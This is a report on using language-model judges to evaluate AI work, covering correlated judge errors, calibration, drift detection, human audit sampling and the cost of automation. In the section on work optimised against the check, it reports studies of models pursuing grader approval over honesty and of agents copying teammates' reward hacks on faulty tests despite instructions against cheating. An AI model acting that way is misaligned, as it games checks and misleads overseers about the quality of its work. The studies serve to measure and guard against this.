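Real models share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. This may be partly because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but the method fails whatever the cause. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. More accurate judges may therefore be worse at exposing each other's mistakes.

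*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often judge models are wrong on the same items. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

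A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r, it is

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Here r was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. Many of the items were ambiguous, but even where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Comparable panels of people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8, assuming human raters are interchangeable. The Dawid-Skene algorithm's answers were right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote (72.0%).

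Kohli's judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer recent. Rao and Callison-Burch tested newer ones in September and October 2026. They gave three ordinary judge models the questions on which Jev, a model of the same kind as the Decider, had made its most confident errors. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answers 96.0% of the time, when the expected rate for independent errors was 50.3%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Larger models from the same three companies repeated the errors nearly as often.

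Some of these may not be errors. Most of Jev's confident "errors" were on questions where the human raters had also disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. If so, the judges applied the criteria correctly but the criteria were incomplete, and only someone who knew what the raters meant could establish that.

### Asking one judge several times

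A company with only one judge might ask it the same question repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) proves that three readings are enough to recover the success rate and the judge's error rates if J is above zero and the readings are independent given the truth.

They then tested the independence assumption by having seven open models judge 250 answers ten times each under three different prompts. On the easier of two sets of answers, ten repeated judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The standard method treats a judge's consistency as accuracy, and its 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate missed the value from human labels in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and answer set.

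Zhang and Martinez improved the results by adding a parameter for the correlation between readings. On the easier set, the new intervals for the success rate and the false-acceptance rate contained the true value 90% of the time, close to the intended 95%. This is the best evidence here that calibration without labels can work. But the method requires a judge with a high J and errors that follow the assumed statistical pattern, and the researchers could check the intervals only because people had labelled the answers.

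Other methods, such as the one in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), model the overlap between judges. Medical researchers have the same difficulty with diagnostic tests, and *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that the analyst needs to know which tests make related errors. This is fairly clear in advance for two blood tests for the same biological process, but much harder to predict for two language models.

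### What no number of judges can establish

The blind-spot example is a case of a general theorem. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if judges' errors can be related in any way, their verdicts are compatible with every success rate from 0% to 100%. This is because the verdicts might be unrelated to the truth, and then any success rate would produce the same pattern of verdicts. Assuming that good outputs get at least as many acceptances as bad ones doesn't help, because both could still get the same number. Without further assumptions, any method that always gives a valid 95% interval must return the whole range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

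Known limits on a judge's error rates make its verdicts informative again. Suppose a company knows only that its judge accepts at least 90% of good work and rejects at least 70% of bad work. If the judge accepts 66% of all work, the true success rate must be between 51% and 73%. It is 51% if the judge accepts all the good work and 30% of the bad, and 73% if it accepts 90% of the good work and none of the bad. This range holds however the errors are related, but the company needs outside evidence for the two limits.

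*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) describes a way to use such limits to get a more precise estimate. The method uses a small set of human labels to calculate a range for each of the judge's error rates that should contain the true value with 75% probability. From the company's 200 labels, these ranges would be about 86% to 92% for sensitivity and 64% to 75% for specificity. The method then finds the success rate that best fits both the labelled and the unlabelled outputs, while keeping the error rates within their ranges.

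This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as the weighted prediction-powered estimator, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence increased the reduction to about 30% in the best case. The method still depends on human labels. Shen and colleagues show that if the company fixes the error rates at wrong values, the resulting bias never disappears, however much data it collects.

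### When a bias can be measured without labels

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, July 2026) reached a similar result for judges that compare two outputs. Suppose a judge treats elaborate reports as one point better than plain ones. The elaborate reports may really be a point better, or they may be no better and the judge is adding a point for style. Both explanations predict the same verdict in every comparison, so no number of comparisons can show which is correct. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the comparisons contained exactly zero information about the size of the bias, and collecting 26 times as many made no difference.

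Statistical software will still produce a "corrected" ranking, but the correction assumes that style and quality are unrelated, and it makes the ranking worse when they are related. On a set of news summaries where people tended to prefer the longer ones, the method found 52% of the best summaries without a correction for length and 43% with it.

Xu and colleagues propose two solutions. The first uses a small set of trusted comparisons, from people or a stronger judge, to test whether the correction helps. With at least ten comparisons, no harmful correction passed the test in 6,000 trials at each sample size. The second needs no labels: the company writes the same content in a plain and an elaborate version and has the judge compare them. Since the quality is the same, any consistent preference that remains after swapping the order is bias.

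The second method is a success for automation, but it measures only biases that someone has thought of. It also assumes that the extra words add nothing, though a client new to the subject may find the longer version more useful.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, estimate length bias from ordinary comparisons. This works because they give each AI model a single level of ability across all its answers, while length varies from answer to answer. If a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the estimate will count some of that quality as bias. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet validated at scale whether such corrected scores measure what they should.

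### How DeepSeekMath-V2 replaced human labels

The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone furthest in practice. Its model DeepSeekMath-V2 writes mathematical proofs in ordinary prose. A proof checker such as Lean can't read these, so Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek had to build a verifier.

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a random sample as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed).
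2. They trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and give it a score. The closer its score was to the experts', the higher its reward.
3. This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. The experts therefore scored the verifier's criticisms too, and the team used these scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults were real and justified the score.
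4. They retrained the verifier with the meta-verifier's assessment as part of its reward. The average quality of its criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The meta-verifier did this grading, so the improvement isn't independent evidence.
5. They trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the main reward. Its new proofs were harder to check, and the verifier needed new labels to keep up.

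Experts first supplied these labels with the verifier's help, and the team then automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a fault. If enough of the lowest-scoring analyses passed this check, the proof got that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof got a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

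The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

People still did a good deal of the work. They wrote the scoring rules and provided the first labels for both the proofs and the criticisms. Quality checks measured the automated labels against experts' judgements. Shao and colleagues report that the two aligned well, but give no agreement rate. Experts also graded the competition proofs. Without those grades, the headline results would have rested on the system's assessment of its own work.

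The automated labelling also protects better against false rejections than against false acceptances. The meta-verifier catches invented faults, which would cause false rejections, but it doesn't check analyses that found no faults. If the verifier can't detect a certain kind of fault, every analysis will miss it, the proof will get a 1, and the next round of training will reward the verifier for missing it again. Repeating the analysis helps only with faults that the verifier sometimes detects. The experts' final grades suggest that consistently missed faults weren't a serious problem in competition mathematics, where the standard for a valid proof is unusually clear.

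### Whether calibration needs people

Verdicts alone provably can't calibrate a judge. The company also needs either an assumption about the errors or information from outside the panel. Calibration doesn't always need human labels, because that information could come from running the code, from a fault that a program planted, or from sales figures that later show whether a forecast was right.

Whether a particular group of judges makes sufficiently unrelated errors has to be tested. The current evidence is discouraging, but future models could differ more from one another, and the DeepSeek result shows that a system can go through several rounds of training after people provide the first labels. To test the judges it uses for its own work, a company needs some outputs whose quality it knows by other means, because the verdicts alone can't show whether the judges' errors are related, as in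 the blind-spot example.

For much office work, the only other way to check is to ask someone. A recommendation is acceptable if it serves the client's purposes, and the client decides what those are. A model may predict the client's verdict very well, perhaps better than another specialist would, but the client's verdict is still the standard for judging the prediction. People can settle the requirement for a formal proof once, by agreeing on the statement to be proved, but a client's priorities can change, which can make old labels wrong even if the judge hasn't changed.

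## Human review once the system is running

After a company has calibrated its judge model, the judge starts making some decisions that nobody checks. People still review escalated cases to improve those decisions, and a separate random audit sample to measure how often the judge is wrong.

### Escalated cases and the audit sample

Suppose the judge marks 600 of its 6,600 monthly acceptances as doubtful, and the company sends those to human reviewers, who find 300 of them faulty. The judge wrongly accepted 1,200 deliverables in total, so the other 900 are among the 6,000 it did not mark as doubtful.

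| Judge's acceptances | Number | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Confident | 6,000 | 900 | 15% |
| All | 6,600 | 1,200 | 18% |

Escalation stops 300 faulty deliverables and lowers the faulty share of what customers receive from 18% to 14%. But the company can't work out the 15% from the escalated cases, because they could contain the same 300 faults whether there were no confident errors or thousands. A confident false acceptance never reaches a reviewer, and the company records it as a success.

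Reviewers can find these errors in the audit sample because it is chosen without regard to the judge's verdict or confidence. The sample should also include rejected work, since clients never see the good reports that the judge rejects and so won't complain about them.

The company can still use the escalated labels in its estimate if it weights them correctly. Suppose reviewers check 120 randomly chosen confident acceptances and find 18 faulty. That suggests about 900 faults among the 6,000 confident acceptances. Adding the 300 faults found in the 600 escalated cases gives 1,200 out of 6,600, or 18%. Pooling the labels without weights would give 318 out of 720, or 44%.

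### How much a judge can decide alone

To escalate doubtful cases, the company has to choose how confident the judge must be to decide alone. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to set this threshold so that the judge's error rate on the cases it decides stays below a chosen limit. The judges in the paper compared pairs of answers, and a verdict counted as correct if it matched the human preference.

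1. Collect human labels for a calibration set, usually 500 cases in their experiments, and record the judge's verdict and confidence for each.
2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, so that the judge decides only the cases it is most confident about.
3. Count the judge's errors on those cases and calculate the highest error rate that is statistically plausible.
4. Lower the threshold in small steps, and stop before this plausible rate exceeds the limit.

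If later cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, the error rate will stay within the limit with a probability the user chooses, which was 90% in these experiments. In a test on summaries, the target was 90% agreement with people. The method decided 55.7% of the cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. A simpler rule accepted GPT-4's verdict whenever GPT-4 gave it a probability of at least 90%. That rule decided 89.6% of the cases but met the target in only 42.0% of the splits.

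The simpler rule fails because judge models tend to be overconfident. To measure confidence better, Jung and colleagues prompted the judge several times, each time with examples of a different person's past choices, and checked how much the verdicts agreed. Doubtful cases went to a stronger model, but some still remained undecided. A company would send those to people, though people also disagreed more about them than about other cases.

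In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) measure a judge's confidence by asking it twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and averaging the two probabilities. With a limit of 10% wrong verdicts, their four judges decided between 25% and 54% of the MT-Bench comparisons, and just under 10% of those verdicts were wrong. When the same judges had to decide every comparison, 22% to 27% of their verdicts were wrong. With a limit of 5%, the weakest judge decided only 2% of the comparisons and Llama 3.1 70B decided 7%. Stronger recent models should be able to decide more.

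In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), an uncertain judge model searches the web and tries again before it abstains. This lets it decide more factual questions at the same error limit.

These guarantees apply to the error rate across all verdicts and don't show which verdicts are wrong. They also combine false acceptances and false rejections into one rate. If a judge decides 5,000 cases with a 10% error rate and accepts 4,000 of them, all 500 errors could be false acceptances, and 12.5% of the accepted work would be faulty.

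The guarantees also assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues' method still met its target more than 90% of the time when the answers came from models absent from the calibration set, but larger changes could invalidate the guarantee. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) offers a similar guarantee but cautions against treating it as a certificate of correctness. The audit sample shows whether the limit still holds.

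### Why a judge's error rates change

A new version of the judge is the most obvious cause of drift. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was about a third of a standard deviation more lenient. The newer Gemma model was stricter on specially chosen proposals, but on ordinary ones the difference was small and uncertain. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the ordinary proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments about each.

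Changing a judge's version also replaced 37% to 59% of the proposals it ranked in the top 30%. Some of this turnover was noise, since the ranking also changes when the same judge scores everything twice. The new versions added 12 to 35 percentage points of turnover beyond that noise.

Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge before using it. Their test takes about 200 calls on a small set of fixed cases, some clearly sound and some clearly flawed.

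| Result on the fixed cases | What to do |
|---|---|
| More than half of the scores are identical, or sound and flawed cases get similar scores | Don't use the new judge |
| The ranking changes more than it does when one judge scores the cases twice | Rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Only the general level of the scores changes | Adjust the scores |

When the judge changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, this test indicated that the scores needed adjusting. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the fixed cases but 0.73 stricter on a larger set. A small test can therefore identify the kind of change but underestimate its size.

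Newer judge models don't reliably agree better with people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay scoring. Agreement with human raters clearly changed in four, rising in some and falling in others. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared a series of increasingly large models and a series of successive releases, and found that only one step brought a robust improvement. Some providers also update a model without changing its name, so using a dated version is safer where one is available.

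Error rates can also change when the judge starts grading a new model's work. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used answers from older, weaker models to train small judge models to distinguish right from wrong answers to olympiad-style maths problems. The judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models.

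Part of that drop may have occurred because stronger models make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to detect. But judges trained on the newer models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them, so out-of-date training was also a factor. Questions that weren't in the training data caused an even larger drop in some cases, of up to 10.2 points, even when the same models wrote the answers. General-purpose judges don't have this special training, so their accuracy may change differently over time.

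Sometimes the judge and the AI system stay the same but the work changes. *PromptOps* (2026) lists changes in user behaviour, application policies and the mix of cases as causes of drift. If the company in the example wins its first hospital clients, its judge may never have graded a report on patient data.

Standards can change too, as they did for the graders who revised their criteria while grading. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judge models that check the short messages that explain Netflix's recommendations. Human reviewers found messages that met every required criterion but were confusing. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines that the human raters and the judges use.

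### Work optimised against the check

A judge's verdicts can become less reliable simply because the company uses them to choose or improve the work. Suppose the AI system can revise a rejected deliverable up to three times, and one brief is beyond its ability. The judge has a 30% chance of accepting each bad attempt. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that it wrongly accepts at least one of the four attempts is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, even though its error rate on each attempt is still 30%.

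Netflix also allows three retries and drops a message that still fails. Each week, people review a sample of messages that passed at once, messages that passed after revision and dropped messages, so they can see whether revision improved the messages or only got them past the judge.

Training against a check may also teach a model to pursue the grader's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues measured this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents, which taught some copies that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught others the reverse.

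In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing a coding task. The version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. What the model had learned about the grader therefore influenced its choice much more later in training. The trend appeared on some tasks but not all, and safety training might have reduced it.

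A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the company's goals, except where the grader doesn't reward what the company wants. The grader's verdicts can't reveal these gaps, so human reviewers should judge whether the work serves its purpose as well as whether it meets the rubric.

Cheating can also spread between AI agents that see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the fault instead. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did when they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test every time.

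Agents still copied cheats that had been caught. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one, and 2 when there were two.

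Honest work could not pass the check in these experiments, which gave the agents a stronger incentive to cheat than they would usually have. Even so, a company that finds a false acceptance should remove it from any record its agents can read, because marking it as rejected may not be enough.

### When a worse judge looks like better work

Suppose the judge's specificity falls from 70% to 50%. Its sensitivity stays at 90%, and the true success rate stays at 60%.

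| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good deliverables accepted | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| Faulty deliverables accepted | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Raw judge score | 66% | 74% |
| Score corrected with the old error rates | 60% | 73% |
| Faulty share of accepted work | 18% | 27% |
| True success rate | 60% | 60% |

The company's reports show a large improvement, but its customers receive 800 more faulty deliverables a month. The correction doesn't reveal the problem because it uses the old specificity. The total number of acceptances doesn't reveal it either, since it would be the same if the work really had improved to 73%.

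The company can detect the change by reviewing a random sample of accepted work. Let p₀ be the old faulty share (0.182) and p₁ the new one (0.270). For an 80% chance of detecting the rise and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of acceptances to review is

n = [(1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

which is about 130. Among 130 acceptances, the company would expect about 24 faulty ones before the change and 35 after it, and would raise the alarm at about 31. A monthly audit sample of 200 deliverables contains 130 to 150 acceptances, which is just enough.

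This calculation treats the old rate of 18% as exact. If that rate comes from an earlier sample, the company needs about 275 reviewed acceptances from each period. Testing every month also raises the risk of a false alarm, from 5% in a single month to 46% over a year. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, the company would have to review about 250 acceptances a month. It could review fewer acceptances by keeping the monthly sample at 200 and, after an alarm, drawing a second sample before changing anything.

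More frequent testing makes false alarms even more likely. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated the common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result, and found that it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li instead uses a running score that starts at 1 and tends to grow only if the judge has changed. If nothing has changed, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks it.

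Some faults, such as a report that reveals another client's data, are too serious to tolerate at 18% or even 2%. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen acceptances and find no such fault, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 clean reviews only about 5% of the time. More generally, the upper limit after *n* reviews without a fault is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. One fault in the 300 raises the limit to 1.6%. Even a rate just below 1% could mean up to 66 such reports among 6,600 acceptances. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean reviews.

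### Fixed cases that show whether the judge changed

An alarm from the audit sample doesn't show whether the judge or the work has changed. To find out, the company can keep a set of old outputs with human labels and have the judge regrade them regularly. These outputs never change, so a consistent change in the verdicts must come from the judge.

Li tested this by replacing one Gemini model with another partway through a stream of graded answers. With 200 fixed cases, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. With 50 cases, regraded a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60. On a second dataset, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs with 200 cases.

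Rerunning the judge on fixed cases can't reveal changes in the work itself. In the example, specificity might have fallen because the AI system's mistakes became harder to spot. The judge would then give the same verdicts on the old cases, and only the new audit sample would show a problem.

| Verdicts on fixed cases | Errors in the audit sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Increased | The judge changed |
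| Unchanged | Increased | The work or the standards changed |
| Changed | No clear increase | The judge changed, with little effect on current work so far |

If the judge gives scores, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests also tracking how many new scores fall outside the range that the human labels cover. The method does not report an absolute success rate when many scores fall outside that range and the calibration gives little guidance near the edges of the range.

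### Mistakes by reviewers

An audit is only as accurate as its reviewers. Suppose the reviewers become careless and miss 30% of the faults just as the judge's specificity falls. Then 27% of the accepted work is faulty, but the reviewers find faults in only 19% of it. This is close to the 18% they found before, so they don't notice the drift.

Tiredness and boredom both reduce accuracy. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people who watched a dial for rare signals missed more of them after the first half hour. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers may therefore become worse at finding faults as the AI system improves and faults become rarer.

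Reviewers also tend to defer to an automated verdict, like the crowdworkers who adopted a model's suggested labels. Experience reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when it was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency, known as automation bias.

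The simplest remedy is to hide the judge's verdict from the reviewer. The company should also put accepted, rejected and escalated work in one queue, because separate queues would reveal the verdicts. For escalated cases, the judge's comments may help the reviewer find a problem, so the company can show them after the reviewer has recorded a first opinion.

Planted cases measure how many faults reviewers miss. The company takes sound deliverables, adds realistic faults to some of them, and mixes them all into the review queue. If reviewers find 32 of 40 planted faults, their detection rate is about 80%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The deliverables left sound help identify reviewers who reject too much. The company must leave all planted cases out of its estimate of the judge's errors. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that security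 staff inspect.

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Double review avoids this problem by having two people check the same real work separately. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faulty deliverables, the other finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 20, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the faulty deliverables, the total is about 30. Together the reviewers found 26, which suggests they missed about four. The true number is likely higher, because some faults are hard for everyone to see.

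Reviewers' errors also raise the upper bound that the rule of three gives for the rate of serious faults. If reviewers detect only 80% of these faults, 300 reviews that find none support a bound of about 1.25%, not 1%.

### A review schedule

During its tests, Netflix had people review about 300 messages a week, with extra coverage of new titles, where drift was most likely. At least three raters labelled each message, and the team scored the judge and each rater against the majority label. An alert went off if the judge scored more than two standard deviations below the average rater, either on the whole sample or on new titles alone.

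This limit adjusts to the difficulty of the week's sample, because raters disagree more about hard messages. But it becomes looser if the raters get careless, so it needs planted cases or another check on the raters. The judge stayed within the limit throughout a five-week test with tens of millions of members, so the procedure for responding to an alert has never run in live use.

The company with 10,000 monthly deliverables could review about 50 random ones a week, which would provide the monthly sample of 200 and reveal a large change sooner. It could also have the judge regrade the same 200 cases every week. Some events require new labels immediately.

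| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| New judge version, prompt or rubric | Run the old and new judges on the fixed cases, then measure the new judge's errors on a fresh sample |
| New version of the AI system | Label a random sample of its work and measure the judge's errors on it separately |
| New type of client or task | Review a separate sample from that group |
| Changed requirements | Revise the rubric and relabel the fixed cases |
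| The AI system starts training on the judge's verdicts or revising work to satisfy them | Review more of the work that passed, and keep a second check that the system never trains against |

Google's guidance from October 2026, reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), overlaps with this schedule. It recommends grading the same output several times, since widely varying scores suggest an ambiguous rubric. It also recommends comparing the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, such as kappa, because a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the test outputs are good.

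Google also recommends using several judges, including at least two different models, and watching for changes in how often they agree. According to the guidance, this can reveal deterioration without immediate human review, but it won't if the models miss the same mistakes. Steady agreement therefore doesn't justify reviewing less work, though a rise in disagreement is a good reason to review more.

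If the audit sample crosses its limit, the company can respond in this order.

1. Draw a second random sample to rule out a false alarm. For serious faults, skip this step and act at once.
2. Stop reporting scores that rely on the old error rates. Until recalibration is complete, use the new human labels to estimate the success rate.
3. Escalate more of the accepted work, starting with the kinds that contained the new faults.
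4. Regrade the fixed cases. If the verdicts have changed, go back to the previous judge version where possible. If they haven't, read the new false acceptances to find out what changed in the work or the standards.
5. Revise the judge's prompt or rubric, and test it on labelled outputs that played no part in the revision. A person should approve the new version, and the company should keep the old one in case it needs to switch back.
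6. Recheck work that the judge accepted since the last satisfactory sample, beginning with the deliverables that could do the most harm, and tell the clients who received faulty ones.

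## What automation saves

How much AI saves depends largely on who checks the work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, an expert took on average 404 minutes to do a task, worth $361 at the occupation's median wage, and 109 minutes ($86) to review a model's attempt. GPT-5's attempt cost about $0.76, which made it 474 times cheaper than the expert's before counting the review.

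Suppose an expert reviews one attempt by the model and does the task from scratch if the attempt isn't good enough. Let M be the cost of the attempt, R the cost of the review, H the cost of the expert doing the task, and w the share of attempts that are good enough. The average cost per task is

M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5's w was 39.0%, which gives a cost of $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307, only 1.18 times cheaper than $361. Trying the model first saves money only if wH is greater than M + R, so at these costs w has to be above 24%. GPT-4o's w was 12.5%, and using it made the work more expensive.

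This result depends heavily on what counts as "good enough". Patwardhan and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure if graders preferred a professional's work, but work that loses a comparison may still be usable. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing attempts, they called only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. If the expert had redone only those attempts, which made up about 18% of all tasks, GPT-5 would have been 2.4 times cheaper.

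The $86 may be too high, because it comes from graders who were comparing at least two pieces of work. The calculation also leaves out the cost of reviewing the professional's own work, which would make AI look better, and the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which would make it look worse.

### Newer models with the same review

Models have improved quickly on GDPval. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports a score of 70.9% for GPT‑5.2, and its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports 84.9% for GPT‑5.5. Both scores count ties as successes. The 39.0% for GPT-5 probably does too, since The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* compares the 70.9% with 38.8% for GPT-5.

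OpenAI put the cost of a GPT-5.2 attempt at less than 1% of an expert's, or at most $3.61. The table shows how many times cheaper each arrangement is than an expert working alone, assuming that GPT-5.5 costs $3.61 per attempt and a review still costs $86.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 474 | 100 |
| Expert review, one attempt | 1.18 | 2.5 |
| Free and perfect check, one attempt | 1.63 | 6.2 |
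| Free and perfect check, retry until it passes | 185 | 85 |

The saving with expert review has grown from 15% to 60%, and the price of the model hardly affects it. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, measured a cost of $7.63 per task for Claude Fable 5.1 on a different set of tasks. If GPT-5.5 cost that much per task, it would still be 2.4 times cheaper than the expert.

Review makes up about 60% of the total cost with GPT-5.5, compared with 28% with GPT-5. If each review still cost $86, even a model that never failed would be only four times cheaper than the expert. Cutting the cost of a review to $20 would help more, since GPT-5.5 would then be 4.6 times cheaper than the expert even if its work didn't improve.

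Comparable scores for the latest models are hard to find. The benchmark tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* don't include GDPval, and Artificial Analysis uses an adapted version that rates models relative to one another. GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse on the adapted version than its predecessor, so the success rate may not keep rising with every release.

### What a perfect check would add

In the third row of the table, a free check that makes no mistakes replaces the expert's review. GPT-5 still saves less than 40%, because an expert has to redo 61% of the tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues also report a figure of 1.63, but theirs is for unlimited attempts with a paid review of each one.

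Retrying changes the result much more. If GPT-5 succeeds on 39% of attempts, it needs about 2.6 attempts per task, which cost $1.95 in total. The expert costs 185 times as much. This ratio is lower for GPT-5.5 only because the table assumes a higher price per attempt.

But this calculation assumes that every task has the same chance of success on every attempt. In practice, some tasks will be beyond the model. If an expert has to do just one task in ten, automation can't make the work more than ten times cheaper, however little the other nine cost.

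### Retrying against an imperfect check

Suppose the company's usual judge model, which accepts 90% of good work and 30% of bad work, checks GPT-5's attempts. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts about 35 good ones and 18 bad ones, so about a third of the accepted work is faulty. If GPT-5 retries every rejected task until the judge accepts it, each task costs about $1.42 before paying for the judge. About a third of the results are still faulty, because each round of accepted work has the same mix of good and bad.

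GPT-5.5's higher success rate would lower the share of accepted work that is faulty to under 6%, if the judge were equally good at spotting its mistakes.

Retrying can make the share worse if some tasks are harder than others. The company's AI system produces good work 60% of the time. It might have a 60% chance on every brief, or it might always succeed on 6,000 briefs and always fail on the other 4,000. The table shows the second case.

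| Attempts allowed | Good work accepted | Faulty work accepted | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,400 | 1,200 | 18% |
| 2 | 5,940 | 2,040 | 26% |
| 4 | 5,999 | 3,040 | 34% |
| Unlimited | 6,000 | 4,000 | 40% |

If every brief had a 60% chance, the faulty share would stay at 18% no matter how many attempts the company allowed. Real work usually falls between these two cases.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often faulty programs pass tests when models make repeated attempts at short programming problems. Models made up to 200 attempts at each problem, and the first program to pass the standard tests counted as the answer. A much larger set of hidden tests then showed whether it was correct. The share of faulty answers rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy problems early and the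 later passes came mostly from hard ones. In one problem, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty version turned decimals into whole numbers and passed, because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

The researchers then gave each correct answer a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though the researchers subtracted nothing for the attempts. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to use the model at all. For some models the faulty share rose slowly, so more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

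With the same penalty, the company in the table should stop after one round. The first round is worth 5,400 − 4 × 1,200, or 600. The second adds 540 good deliverables and 840 faulty ones, for a loss of 2,820.

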